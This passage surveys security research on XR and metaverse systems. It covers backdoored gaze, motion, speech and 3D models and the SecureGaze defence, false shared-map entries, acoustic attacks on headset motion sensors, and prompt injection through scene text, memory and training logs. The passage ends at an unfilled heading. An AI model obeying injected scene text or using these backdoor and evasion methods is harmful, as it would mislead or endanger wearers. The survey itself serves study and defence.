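A headset maker may not have enough eye recordings of its own, even with federated learning, and may turn to a public dataset or to a finished model from another organisation. Either can contain a backdoor, with a trigger such as a coloured square, a sound or an arm movement. Write f for the model, x for an ordinary input, y for the correct output, A(x) for the same input with the trigger added and y_T for the attacker's target, the output that the trigger should produce. The attacker wants both

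f(x) ≈ y and f(A(x)) ≈ y_T.

Testing a model on fresh, correctly labelled examples can reveal untargeted poisoning, but even a very large test set won't expose a backdoor unless one of the examples happens to contain the square or sound that triggers it.

Nobody appears to have published a backdoor attack on the perception models of a commercial headset. The experiments so far have used webcams, motion-capture recordings, speech datasets and collections of 3D shapes.

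### Poisoned datasets and ready-made models

Gaze models need a lot of eye-tracking data, which is scarce and hard to collect. *SecureGaze* (Du, Jia and Liu, 2025) describes how developers get around this by using unverified public datasets, paying someone else to do the training, or downloading a trained model. Companies, research institutes and individuals offer trained models on sites like GitHub.

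An attacker who poisons a dataset adds the trigger to some of the images, changes the labels and publishes the collection, without knowing or controlling which model the victim will train or how. An attacker who publishes a finished model also controls the training, and can adjust it to make the trigger invisible or the backdoor harder to detect. The victim also has less to examine, since the download may contain only weights. The finished model is probably the greater risk for a small developer, because downloading it saves the cost of both data and computing.

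### The white-tape experiment

The gaze models that Du and colleagues studied estimate the direction in which a person is looking from a picture of their face. To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger and a target direction, adds the trigger to a small share of the training images and replaces their gaze labels with the target. The model still learns from the clean images to use the eyes, but in the poisoned images the eyes don't help and the trigger predicts the label perfectly, so it also learns to link the trigger to the target direction. After training, the model estimates that anyone who appears with the trigger is looking in that direction, wherever their eyes point.

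Du and colleagues tried five attacks with digital triggers on two public datasets. One attack pastes the same red square into every poisoned image. Another also uses a fixed square but adds it only to images in which the person was already looking close to the target, so the labels stay correct. Of the other three, one warps the image slightly, one generates a different pattern for each image, and one adds noise that people can't see. With the trigger present, the gaze estimates were on average 0.72 to 3.25 degrees from the target.

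They also tested a physical trigger, a piece of white tape on the face. They made the poisoned training images by pasting a white square onto existing photographs, so they didn't have to photograph anyone wearing tape. To test the trigger, a webcam filmed four people as they watched a red square move from corner to corner of a 24-inch monitor. With the tape on, the average angle between the estimated gaze direction and the attacker's target was 0.98 to 1.71 degrees, depending on the person. Without the tape, it was 9.77 to 18.9 degrees.

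The larger figures are expected from a working model, because people who look at the corners of a screen are looking away from the target. Without the tape, the estimates formed four groups matching the corners, but with it they collapsed into one group around the target. The test was small, with one trigger and one target direction, but the effect was large for all four people.

### Why defences for classifiers fail

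Most defences against backdoors were designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. For each answer, a common method searches for the smallest change that, when applied to any input, makes the model give that answer. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. A face recogniser trained to identify 100 people needs 100 searches.

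A gaze direction can take any value within a range, so a defender cannot check every possible direction one by one. The defender could divide the range into squares of one degree, but a field of 60 by 60 degrees has 3,600 of them. At 12 minutes per search, the time Du and colleagues' method took, searching them all would take 30 days. Larger squares would save time but make the search less accurate.

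Other defences look for a few neurons that switch on when the trigger appears, and remove them. This suits classifiers because their last step picks the answer with the highest score. If the trigger gives one answer a score of 50 and the rest are near 10, the other neurons can shift the scores by 5 either way without changing the result. A gaze model instead outputs a weighted sum of all the features in its last layer, so a shift of 5 degrees from the other neurons moves the estimate by 5 degrees. To keep the estimate fixed, the trigger has to affect all the features together, which leaves no small group of neurons to remove.

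### Reconstructing the trigger and repairing the model

Du and colleagues' defence, also called SecureGaze, starts from that weighted sum. Write h for the list of features that the model computes from an image, w_j for the weights that turn them into the j-th gaze angle and b_j for a constant. In the models they trained, the output is

g_j = w_j · h + b_j = ‖w_j‖ ‖h‖ cos α_j + b_j,

where α_j is the angle between h and w_j. If triggered images all lead to nearly the same gaze direction, the angles α_j should be nearly the same too. Du and colleagues divided the variance of these angles in triggered images by the variance in clean ones. For four attacks the ratio was between 0.031 and 0.049. The length of h was no use as a sign, since the same ratio for lengths ranged from 0.04 to 2.57.

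A defender who receives a suspicious model knows neither the trigger nor the target. SecureGaze therefore trains a second network to alter clean images so as to minimise

λ₁V + λ₂R + S.

Here V is the variance of the gaze estimates for the altered images, R is the ratio of angle variances, S is the average change to the pixels, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight V and R. The network searches for a small change that makes everybody seem to look the same way. The direction doesn't have to be specified in advance, so one search replaces the thousands.

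In early attempts, the network smeared the eyes instead of finding the trigger. Smearing the eyes also makes the estimates more alike, because it removes the features the model measures. Du and colleagues solved this by calculating how strongly each pixel affects the estimate and limiting how much the network could change the most sensitive pixels, which are mostly around the eyes.

A backdoored model needs a smaller change to reach the target than a clean one does, because the backdoor already provides a shortcut. SecureGaze flags a model if the change is more than two standard deviations below the average for ten clean models. Du and colleagues tested the method on 200 models with digital backdoors and 40 clean ones. It caught 199 of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5 of the clean ones.

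SecureGaze's false alarms matter more than its overall accuracy, which was 92.5% on one dataset and 94.5% on the other. If 10 of 1,000 downloadable gaze models had a backdoor, SecureGaze would, at the same rates, flag all 10 and also about 124 clean models. Only about 2% of clean models should fall below the threshold if their scores follow a normal distribution, so the ten models used to set it were probably too few. On three further datasets, one for gaze and two for head position, SecureGaze correctly classified 60 clean and 60 backdoored models, although the head-position tests used different settings.

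To repair a model, the defender trains it further on clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger, all with correct gaze labels. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. The table shows the results on the dataset of 15 laptop users.

| Digital trigger | Distance from the attacker's target, before and after repair | Distance from the true gaze, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
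| Fixed red square | 3.25° → 17.2° | 14.8° → 3.59° |
| Fixed square, correct labels | 0.72° → 16.4° | 15.4° → 2.51° |
| Slight warping | 1.31° → 15.3° | 15.9° → 3.29° |
| Pattern that differs by image | 3.19° → 15.6° | 14.4° → 3.50° |
| Hidden noise | 3.04° → 14.2° | 14.4° → 4.12° |

The repair also worked against the sixth attack, the tape. With the tape still on, the estimates for the four people moved to between 7.6 and 16.6 degrees from the target and formed four groups again. After the 12-minute search, the repair takes about 100 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

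Du and colleagues adapted seven existing defences to compare with SecureGaze, two for detection and five for repair. They scored detection by the probability that a backdoored model is rated more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. With all the attacks combined, SecureGaze scored 0.998 and 0.986 on the two datasets, while the adapted methods scored between 0.385 and 0.530. In a repair test with the warping attack, SecureGaze outperformed all five adapted repair methods, and the three that remove neurons did poorly.

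An attacker who trains the model can try to evade the defence by adding a penalty that keeps the angles spread out. With a strong penalty, SecureGaze's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.5%, which means it missed about half of the backdoored models if its results on the clean ones stayed the same. The gaze estimates missed the attacker's target by 10.8 degrees, so Du and colleagues consider this attack ineffective. But the estimates were also 12.8 degrees from the true gaze, so the attack would still work for someone who only wanted to break the eye tracking, not steer the estimate to a particular button.

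SecureGaze also needs clean images with correct labels. In the experiments, these came from the same datasets as the training images, but a company that downloaded a model because it had no gaze data would first have to collect some.

### From webcams to headsets

Du and colleagues chose full-face images because webcams and phone cameras are common. The larger of their two datasets contains 2.5 million pictures from phones' front cameras, so the results are most relevant to a metaverse app that tracks gaze through a phone. A headset's eye cameras sit a few centimetres from the eyes and would not capture tape on a cheek. The trigger would have to be on an eyelid, the lashes, a pair of glasses or the headset's lenses. Near-eye cameras also usually work in infrared, so a mark that people can see may not show up in their images.

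A trigger's position can matter even with an ordinary camera. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested everyday objects as triggers for face recognition, including sunglasses, bandanas, white tape and earrings, and the attack failed with earrings. Some eye trackers calculate gaze from a geometric model of the eye. If a neural network only locates the pupil, a backdoor would have to move the pupil's estimated position, and nobody seems to have tested whether this works.

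An attacker must also get the trigger into the eye cameras' images. Malicious software could add it quickly (pasting a fixed square took only 0.3 milliseconds on a desktop computer), but software that can alter the images can probably alter the gaze coordinates directly, so it has little need for a backdoor. A more plausible attacker is a wearer who wants to deceive the system, such as an employee whose training course checks that she is watching, or someone who can touch a shared headset in a school or an arcade and leave a mark on its lenses.

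A common object used as the trigger, such as a popular pair of glasses, would affect far more people, and no one would have to place it. But it would also appear more often in the developer's own tests, where the strange readings might expose the backdoor.

### What a false gaze reading would do

No experiment has measured these consequences on a headset, so they follow only from how each function uses gaze.

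With gaze selection, the user looks at a button and confirms with a pinch or a click. A backdoor could make the headset register a different button. At a distance of one metre, an error of 1.71 degrees is about 3 cm, which is small enough to hit a large button. But the target direction is fixed relative to the camera, which moves with the head, so the attacker's button would have to be in that direction when the user confirms. This is easiest with a menu that follows the head.

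Many headsets save computing power through foveated rendering, which draws only the area around the user's gaze in full detail. If a backdoor kept the gaze reading fixed, the sharp area would stay in one place while the eyes moved, and the user would see a blurred scene. Most users would notice, so this attack is more useful for sabotage than for covert purposes. *EyeSpy* (2026) describes an attack that involves no backdoor but shows how closely the graphics workload can follow the gaze reading. The researchers recovered gaze coordinates on several platforms from a single measure of graphics performance, and they notified the headset makers Varjo and Meta.

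Gaze backdoors pose a limited threat to login. Owners unlock Apple's Vision Pro with a passcode or with Optic ID, which recognises the iris. A false gaze direction doesn't change the iris, so opening the headset to a stranger would take a separate backdoor in the recognition model. If the owner enters the passcode by looking at the digits, a gaze backdoor could select the wrong ones and lock them out, but it would not reveal the code. *GAZEleak* (2026) describes an attack that aims to learn the passcode by observing the headset from outside.

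Attention measurement is the easiest function to exploit for money. Du and colleagues suggest that false readings could exaggerate interest in an advertisement or product. If a platform paid creators for the time visitors spent looking at a sponsored object, a creator could hire people to visit with the trigger on. They would have to keep the object in the target direction, but the reading could be moderately wrong and still count.

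### Backdoors in motion, speech and 3D models

There seem to be no published backdoor experiments on headset hand tracking, and the nearest evidence concerns whole-body motion. *BadHMP* (Xu, Wang and Chang, 2024) attacks models that predict how a person will move over the next second. A virtual world could use such predictions to hide network delay. The trigger is a particular movement of the left arm, copied from a real recording and rescaled to each person's bones so that it looks natural. When the input contains this movement, the model predicts a whole-body movement the attacker chose.

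With 10% of the training data poisoned, the backdoored model's predictions one second ahead on normal recordings were off by an average of 121.1 mm per joint, compared with 118.3 mm for a clean model. After the trigger, its predictions were 7.1 mm from the attacker's movement, or 13.8 mm with 2% of the data poisoned. The model predicted the attacker's movement more accurately because it had memorised one path, while real people move unpredictably. Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on 30% of the original clean data, but the distance from the attacker's movement rose only to 21.7 mm. Developers therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a downloaded motion model.

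The harm depends on how far ahead the platform predicts movement. At 80 milliseconds, a clean model's predictions were 37.1 mm from the attacker's movement, compared with 168.5 mm at one second. A backdoor in a model that hides short delays could therefore move an avatar's joints by a few centimetres, which is enough to make it miss a button but not to make it walk away.

Researchers have also attacked models that use motion-sensor data. Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026), in *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, poison synthetic sensor recordings, which developers use when real ones are scarce. They report success with 10% of the data poisoned, a share that would be hard to reach on a large platform. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, use "backdoor" to describe an evasion attack.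 They learn which small changes to the sensor readings fool the model, without altering the model or its training data. Defences that prune neurons had little effect on the attack, and the model contained no planted behaviour for them to remove.

Attackers can deliver triggers to speech models more easily, since sound travels across a room. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used everyday sounds as triggers and reached nearly 100% success with 5% of the training data poisoned, even when the sounds were short or quiet. The creator of a virtual place could play such a sound there, and a visitor's microphone might pick it up from the loudspeakers. The same sound could also occur in a user's home and set off the backdoor by accident, which is bad for the user but may lead to the backdoor's discovery.

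Voice login has the same weakness. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an attack that used emotional speech as the trigger and succeeded up to 98.9% of the time. Another attack used converted voices and reached 99.94% with 1% of the data poisoned. Defences are less developed. According to *SpeechGuard* (2026), defensive methods from image and text models may work on speech, but researchers still need to confirm this.

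Creators can adjust an uploaded 3D object as precisely as an avatar's texture, so they can easily add a trigger. In *STONE*, Shan, Lian and Wang (2025) added a small sphere of points to 3D shapes, and its position and size determined which of several wrong labels the classifier gave. They report success rates of up to 100%. Earlier attacks that kept the training labels correct succeeded only 45% to 66% of the time. A creator might use a sphere like the one in *STONE* to get a banned object past moderation if the platform didn't resample the shape first. Deleting stray points can remove an added sphere, but the triggers in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) only move existing points.

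A model that outputs a whole shape is harder to control. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Blackhole*, attacked autoencoders, which compress a 3D shape and rebuild it, by poisoning 10% of the training data. The backdoored model was meant to rebuild any object containing the trigger as a chosen shape, such as an earphone, but the output kept some features of the original object. They measured the distance between shapes on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. With a trigger that deforms the object, the output was 0.0221 from the earphone. An extra penalty during training reduced this to 0.0138, still about twice the model's error on normal objects, but only an attacker who trains the model can add that penalty. A ball of points worked much better as a trigger, with a distance of 0.0016 even without the penalty.

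Augmented reality also needs the position and angle of real objects, for example to attach a label to a machine. In *6DAttack* (2025), the trigger is a 3D object in the camera image, and it shifts the model's estimate by an amount the attacker chose. A similar gaze backdoor could defeat a defence like SecureGaze, which looks for triggered inputs that all lead to the same output. If the backdoor moved every gaze estimate 10 degrees to the left, the estimates would vary as much as before, so SecureGaze would find no cluster. Du and colleagues tested only backdoors with a single target direction.

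## False data in shared maps and sensor inputs

Planting a backdoor requires access to a model's training data or training process. An attacker without that access can still upload false entries to a map that many devices share, or disturb the sensors of a single headset. Researchers have done both with commercial products, so the evidence for these attacks is more direct than the evidence for poisoning or backdoors.

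### How several devices place the same object

Suppose Ana puts a virtual lamp on a real desk and wants Ben to see it there through his own phone. Her phone films the desk from several angles, and software picks out features, small patches such as corners that are easy to recognise again. The software estimates each feature's 3D position and records its appearance. The phone sends these features to a server along with the lamp's position relative to them, often motion-sensor readings, and sometimes GPS coordinates. The lamp's stored position is called an anchor.

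When Ben's phone films the desk later, the server matches features in the video to the stored ones and works out where his camera is on the map. If the lamp is at p and the camera is at c, the phone draws the lamp at p − c from the camera. For example, if the lamp is 3 metres north of the map's origin and Ben is 1 metre north of the origin, the lamp appears 2 metres north of him. An error of half a metre in c moves the drawn lamp by half a metre.

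The map and the objects on it make up the shared state. For public places, Google, Niantic and Apple run visual positioning systems, which use a device's camera images to locate it on a large 3D map. *OpenFLAME* (2025) notes that the scans behind these maps go out of date as places change. The matching therefore has to tolerate differences between the stored scene and new images, and this tolerance can also help a forged image match.

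### Attacks on Google's and Meta's maps

Slocum, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *That Doesn't Go There*, tested whether a picture of a place could pass for the place itself on three services, using ordinary smartphones with only a normal user's permissions. Google's Cloud Anchors let an app's users share objects within a small area. Google's Geospatial interface works across much of the world, but users can't alter its map because it comes from Google's own Street View images. Meta's Mapillary builds a world map from images that anyone can upload.

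In the write attack on Cloud Anchors, the attacker filmed a photograph of a desk on a monitor and placed a virtual object on the pictured desk. A user at the real desk then saw the object. In the read attack, a victim left a virtual object in a real place, and the attacker retrieved it from somewhere else by filming a photograph of that place. Both attacks required a good picture of the location and access to the victim's session, which the sample app protected only with a guessable room number.

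Slocum and colleagues made 16 attempts in each of six places, then repeated them with extra objects in one of the two views. The table shows the totals.

| Attack on Cloud Anchors | Matching scene | Extra objects in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 76 of 96 | 56 of 96 |
| Write | 56 of 96 | 48 of 96 |
| Write with a marker | 78 of 96 | 73 of 96 |

The write attack's success depended heavily on location. With a matching scene, it worked 16 times out of 16 at an outdoor barbecue but only once in a garden with few flat surfaces, where honest users had the same trouble. In the last row, the attacker included a marked sheet of paper when placing the object and later put the same marks in the real location. Slocum and colleagues report a success rate of over 90% for this version, but their counts support that only if the garden is excluded. The marker works a little like a backdoor trigger but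 is less selective, since the object still appeared about half the time without it.

To test the Geospatial interface, researchers placed 23 objects around a campus and tried to read them from elsewhere by giving a phone a false GPS location and showing it a photograph on a monitor. With the phone at the best distance from the monitor, they read every object in at most two tries. The success rate fell sharply when the phone was farther away.

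The researchers ran the Mapillary experiment in a closed test area with the company's permission. Mapillary accepted all 15 image sequences they uploaded with false GPS data. To demonstrate a possible consequence, they made a "dig safe" sign appear beside an underground gas line. Mapillary had no public augmented reality viewer, so they simulated the victim's view with one they built from its open-source software. They also edited a stop sign into photographs of an empty street, and Mapillary's object detector added the sign to the map. The detector worked correctly, since the edited photographs did contain a stop sign.

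People may well act on such signs. *Is It Real?* (2026) tested four attacks with deceptive virtual content on 26 users of Apple's Vision Pro, and each attack changed the behaviour of 85% to 100% of them. Noticing the deception did not always stop people from going along with it. The study did not test shared maps, but a false entry in one could show the same kind of content to many users.

Slocum and colleagues disclosed their findings to Google and Meta but report no reply or fix from either company. They suggest letting only trusted users write to a map, or scoring contributors on their past behaviour. Regularly changing printed codes at the real location would stop an attacker who has only an old photograph. Human moderators could also check entries, but they would have to be near the places concerned, which is expensive.

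### The boundary between poisoning and evasion

Slocum and colleagues call the write attack poisoning. It does resemble data poisoning in that the false entry stays in place and reaches other users, but no model learns anything from it. Write the system's output as

F(x; θ, M),

where x is the input from a user's device, θ the model's weights and M the stored map. The three kinds of attack change different parts of this expression.

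| Attack | What changes | Who gets wrong results | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | θ, through training | Potentially everyone who uses the model | Retrain the model |
| False map entry | M | Everyone who reads that part of the map | Delete the entry |
| Evasion | x | Usually one user | Block or correct the input |

The distinction is useful mainly because the fixes differ, as the last column shows. A company that finds a false sign on its map can remove it in minutes, but removing poisoned examples from a training set does not change a model already trained on them. Under this distinction, the read attack is a form of evasion, since the attacker sends a false image to a finished system and changes nothing stored there. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) similarly separates attacks on the image a robot submits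 from attacks on the database that image is compared with.

An evasion attack can become poisoning if the false input is later used as training data. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes how a false satellite signal misleads a phone running Google Maps. If the owner shares location data, the provider may use the false position to train its database for locating phones by nearby networks. The same would happen if a company trained an object detector on forged street images from its own map.

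### Evasion on a headset

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a small change Δx to the input x that moves the output of a fixed model F as far as possible, without changing any one input value by more than a chosen limit ε. An attacker who wants a particular output y_T instead minimises ‖F(x + Δx) − y_T‖ within the same limit.

Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect on a model's output. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input value up or down by ε, in whichever direction helps the attack. For example, a model might take an image with 10,000 pixels, and its output might move by 0.01 for each unit of change in a pixel. Changing one pixel by 0.01 would move the output by only 0.0001, but changing all of them by that amount in the right directions would move it by 1. Stronger methods repeat this in small steps or look for the smallest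 change that alters the answer. All these methods work best with exact gradients, which an attacker can calculate from a stolen copy of the model.

A headset complicates the search because its cameras deliver continuous video. A pattern on a wall looks different in every frame, so the attacker needs one pattern q that works well on average:

maximise (1/T) Σ ‖F(x_t + v_t(q)) − F(x_t)‖,

where T is the number of frames and v_t(q) is the change that the pattern causes in frame t. Most headsets also combine their cameras with motion sensors, which a pattern on a wall doesn't affect. On the other hand, tracking software builds each position estimate on the previous one, so an error from a few bad frames can last. The attacker may also be in the same room, or be the wearer, who might want to cheat in a game. In a virtual scene, a creator can control a texture exactly, and can even place text there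 for a language model to read, which is a separate kind of attack.

Most of the evidence on visual tracking comes from studies of systems other than headsets. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) applies gradient methods to the neural networks that pick out features for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a device maps its surroundings and finds its own place in them. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers sent false signals to the laser scanners of ground vehicles and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in three localisation programs. This result is a weak guide to headsets, which mostly track with cameras and motion sensors.

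Kundu, Denton and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Virtual Reality Experiences*, attacked a VR model that estimates from eye and head movements how sick a user feels. The system uses the estimate to ease sickness by blurring the picture or narrowing the field of view. Their attack alters the sensor data so that the model misjudges the sickness and the system doesn't make these adjustments. The strongest version cut one model's accuracy by a factor of 5.69 on a dataset with 27 participants and 4.65 on another with 35. At the first rate, a model that started at 90% accuracy would fall to about 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common levels of sickness.

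The researchers also tried the attack on people riding a virtual roller coaster with an HTC Vive Pro Eye, and report that it made the experience much worse. Their defence checks which inputs drove each prediction, since altered data tends to produce unusual explanations. It detected attacks with 90% and 94% accuracy on the two datasets. The researchers built both the sickness model and the software that responded to it, so the result doesn't show a weakness in the headset as sold. The attacker also has to access the data on its way to the model, which is harder than playing a sound nearby.

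### Sound and the motion sensors

A headset's motion sensors sit in an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Inside the accelerometer, a tiny mass hangs on springs, and the chip works out the acceleration from how far the mass moves. Sound at the right frequency makes the mass vibrate, so the sensor reports acceleration even when there is none. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Siren Song*, write the reading as

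ŝ(t) = s(t) + A cos(2πft + φ),

where s(t) is the true acceleration and A, f and φ are the strength, frequency and phase of the vibration. The sensor takes readings at fixed intervals. If the vibration completes a whole number of cycles between them, every reading catches it at the same point and the error is always A cos φ. A vibration then looks like a steady push, much as a spinning wheel can appear to stand still on film.

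A steady error in measured acceleration causes a growing position error because the headset integrates acceleration twice to get its position. An acceleration error of a produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds, so an error of 2.1 m/s² would put the position off by 105 metres after ten seconds. Huang and colleagues added this acceleration error to recordings from a ten-second walk and ran them through ORB-SLAM3, a widely used open-source tracking program. The final position was only about 1.1 metres off, which suggests that the camera images corrected nearly all of the error.

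With larger errors, the camera and motion sensor data conflicted so much that ORB-SLAM3 lost track and reset its position to the starting point. ILLIXR, an open research system for extended reality, doesn't reset in this way, and its position estimate drifted without limit, even after the disturbance ended.

On a real HoloLens 2, Microsoft's mixed reality headset, sound caused the same kind of reset in more than 90% of runs. A virtual keyboard slid up and down, a virtual wall stayed in front of the headset as it moved, and a virtual bomb appeared in a private office that the application was supposed to keep separate. The test conditions favoured the attacker. The loudspeaker was within 10 centimetres of the headset, which was mounted on a remote-controlled toy car instead of worn by a person. The attack had no effect when the headset stood still, and it failed below about half the speaker's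 maximum volume. The sound was audible, though rock music largely covered it.

In *False Reality*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) succeeded from farther away and included human wearers in their tests. Using ultrasound, which people can't hear, they disrupted head tracking in 68 of 80 attempts on two Quest 2 headsets, a PICO 4 Pro and a Quest 3. Their longest measured range on a Quest 2 was 2.2 metres. They succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts on the Quest 3, where Huang and colleagues had found no clear response. The two teams' different loudspeakers may explain the disagreement. The positive result is stronger evidence because a failed search could have missed the right signal.

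A headset's safety boundary warns wearers when they are about to leave the clear area. The boundary shifts with the headset's estimate of its own position, so a wrong estimate can endanger wearers. In 15 walks towards a virtual target, people went an average of 0.6 metres past the real boundary. In a separate software simulation, only one of ten volunteers noticed when the virtual world moved at 80% of their actual walking speed. People judge their overall path poorly and unconsciously walk farther to make up the difference.

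Jiang and colleagues also interfered with the handheld controller of a PICO 4 Pro headset while its wearer was steering a robot arm. The arm ended up an average of 0.63 metres off course, and the attack worked in all 15 trials. In a third experiment, a magnetic field caused false readings in the sensor that measures the distance between a headset's two displays. The picture shook, and 15 wearers rated their dizziness at an average of 1.67 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the manufacturers but had received no response when they submitted the paper.

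Researchers can study the effects on people without any sound equipment. *CAESAR* (2026), a mixed reality test platform for search and rescue, adds noise to the headset's position inside the application. This helps measure how a team copes with bad tracking, but an attacker would already need to control the software to do the same.

### Comparing one sensor with another

When a head turns, the gyroscope measures the rotation and the camera image slides sideways. Sound affects only the gyroscope. A headset could therefore calculate the rotation from both and raise an alarm if

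|ω_gyro − ω_camera| > τ,

where ω is the speed of rotation and τ the largest difference that normal use produces. If the gyroscope reports 20 degrees a second while the picture stays still, something is wrong. A low τ catches weaker attacks but also sets off false alarms in dark rooms or during fast movements, when the camera's estimate is poor. Jiang and colleagues propose training a classifier to make this comparison, but they did not build one. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists similar checks for the motion sensors of robots.

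Having several sensors doesn't mean that the software uses them to check one another. The phone in the Google Maps attack combined satellite signals with Wi-Fi, mobile networks and Bluetooth, yet it reported a position close to the false satellite one even when the networks disagreed. Tracking software usually combines sources in a similar spirit. A common rule is

estimate = m + K(c − m),

where m is the position from the motion sensors, c the position from the camera and K a number between 0 and 1 that says how much to trust the camera's correction. If m is wrong by one metre and c is right, the error is 20 centimetres when K is 0.8 but 80 centimetres when K is 0.2. In the attack on the controller, Jiang and colleagues timed the vibration so that it was near zero whenever the camera took a reading. The two sources seemed to agree at those moments, and the software came to rely more on the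 motion sensors.

How the headset responds to a disagreement between its sensors is as important as detecting it. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the mismatch made ORB-SLAM3 reset, which made virtual objects jump. A better response might be to rely on the cameras for a few seconds, or to stop the application and show the real room. Huang and colleagues also suggest filters that block the vibration before it becomes data. Another suggestion is to take readings at random intervals so that the vibration doesn't look like a steady push, but this would require changes to the tracking software. The researchers also suggest fixing virtual objects with anchors stored in the cloud, which works only if the shared map is correct.

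Slocum and colleagues built a check to detect when a camera is pointed at a photograph of a place instead of the place itself. It uses depth, because a depth camera records a monitor as a flat surface whatever room the picture shows. They trained a neural network on colour and depth images from a HoloLens 2 and tested it on three new scenes, where it had a precision of 84% and a recall of 80%. That is too inaccurate for refusing people access automatically, and many phones have no depth camera. An attacker who controls both of the inputs being compared can also make them agree, as Slocum and colleagues did when they combined a photograph of a place with its GPS coordinates.

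Headset wearers can help detect false sensor data. Jiang and colleagues attached a vibration motor costing about a dollar to a PICO 4 Pro headset and made it vibrate harder when the motion sensors reported fast vertical movement. A person who is standing still and feels strong vibration knows that something is wrong. The method needs little computing power. In a very small test with five volunteers, the average score for noticing an attack rose from 1.8 to 3.2 out of 4, while immersion fell only from 2.8 to 2.6.

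Outsiders can't easily find out which checks commercial headsets already make. According to *XR Reality Check* (2025), the major manufacturers don't disclose their tracking algorithms or the main measures of how well those algorithms perform.

### Errors in moderation and age checks

A chat filter or an age-estimation model often has only one input to judge, with no second sensor to check it against. These models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't measure how much harm those mistakes do. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of Roblox's 6 billion daily text messages breaks the rules, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It would miss 60,000 violations a day and block about 6 million harmless messages, slightly more than the number of violations it caught. Accuracy on ordinary messages also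 doesn't measure how well a model handles altered messages, such as those that fooled the classifier of Wikipedia comments, or harmful combinations of harmless objects, which Roblox has struggled to judge.

Setting the threshold for an age check involves a similar trade-off. If a model's estimates are right on average and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years, a platform that admits everyone with an estimated age of at least 18 lets in 16% of 16-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 20 cuts this to 2.3% but turns away 84% of people who have just turned 18. The platform could ask people near the threshold for another form of proof, but it would have to collect more personal data.

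## Prompt injection against assistants and AI characters

In prompt injection, a language model treats an attacker's content as instructions. The attacker may then influence what an assistant or AI character writes and, since some can also build objects, run code or use a person's accounts, what it does. Chat filters and age checks return only a score or a number, so fooling one produces a single wrong decision. On a metaverse platform, the injected instructions could be on a poster, in the name of a virtual object, on the label of a real bottle or in another visitor's speech. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on a headset and on commercial smart glasses, but only on a small scale.

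### Why a model can confuse scene text with instructions

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens. Write s for the developer's instructions, m for stored memories, u for the user's request, c for content from the scene and θ for the model's weights. The model chooses each new token y of its answer from the probabilities

P(y | s, m, u, c, the answer so far; θ).

Developers put markers in the sequence to show where each part begins, and they train the model to give their own instructions priority. But the model learns this priority from examples, and no separate program enforces it.

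The calculation that combines the tokens is called attention. In simplified form, each piece of text i gets a relevance score zᵢ and then a weight

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose only two pieces of text matter: a developer's rule with a score of 2 and a line on a poster with a score of 3. The rule gets 27% of the weight and the poster gets 73%. The formula has no term for who wrote the text. Training can teach a model to give lower scores to text from the scene, but nobody can check that this works for every possible wording. A real model repeats this calculation across many layers, so no single pair of weights determines an answer.

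In older software, a program that queries a database can send the command and the data separately, which prevents the database from running the data as a command. Language models have no such separate channel. A vision-language model, which accepts both text and pictures, converts each picture into a series of vectors and processes them in the same sequence as the text tokens. Developers train it to read writing in pictures because people want help with menus and street signs, so it can also read the writing on an attacker's sticker.

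A model that ignored every instruction in the scene would be much less useful. Someone who asks for help with a flat-pack shelf wants the assistant to follow the printed manual, but not a sticker on the box that recommends a particular shop. The two texts can look alike, so the assistant can distinguish them only by what the user intends.

### How an XR assistant puts a query together

Suppose Ana asks her augmented reality glasses what a bottle in a shop costs. A speech recogniser turns her question into text, and a camera takes a picture. Eye or hand tracking may show which bottle she means. The software combines these inputs with the developer's instructions, any memories it has stored about her and perhaps a list of nearby objects, then sends everything to a language model, usually on a server. The answer comes back as speech or as a label beside the bottle.

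*Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 95 papers on systems that combine language models with XR and found many variations on this arrangement. Some systems send a query only when the user asks something, while others send queries in the background, for example whenever a new object appears. Background queries give an attacker more opportunities, but it is harder to know when they happen.

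The picture may come straight from the camera or be a screenshot that includes virtual objects. It may not match what the wearer sees. *Through Human Eyes and Machine Eyes* (2026) points out that content visible to the system but not to the wearer can influence the model. For example, Ana could get a strange answer because of a sign she never saw.

The creator of a room in a fully virtual world controls every word on its walls. In augmented reality, a false entry in a shared map could make a virtual sign appear in a real street.

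How long the effect lasts depends on what the injected text changes. A poster changes c, so its effect normally ends with the conversation. If the assistant saves something from the poster as a memory, m changes too, and the effect can continue when Ana goes somewhere without a poster. If the company later trains the model on its conversation logs, the effect can enter θ and reach other users, and only in this case is the attack training-data poisoning.

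### Four demonstrations on headsets, glasses and phones

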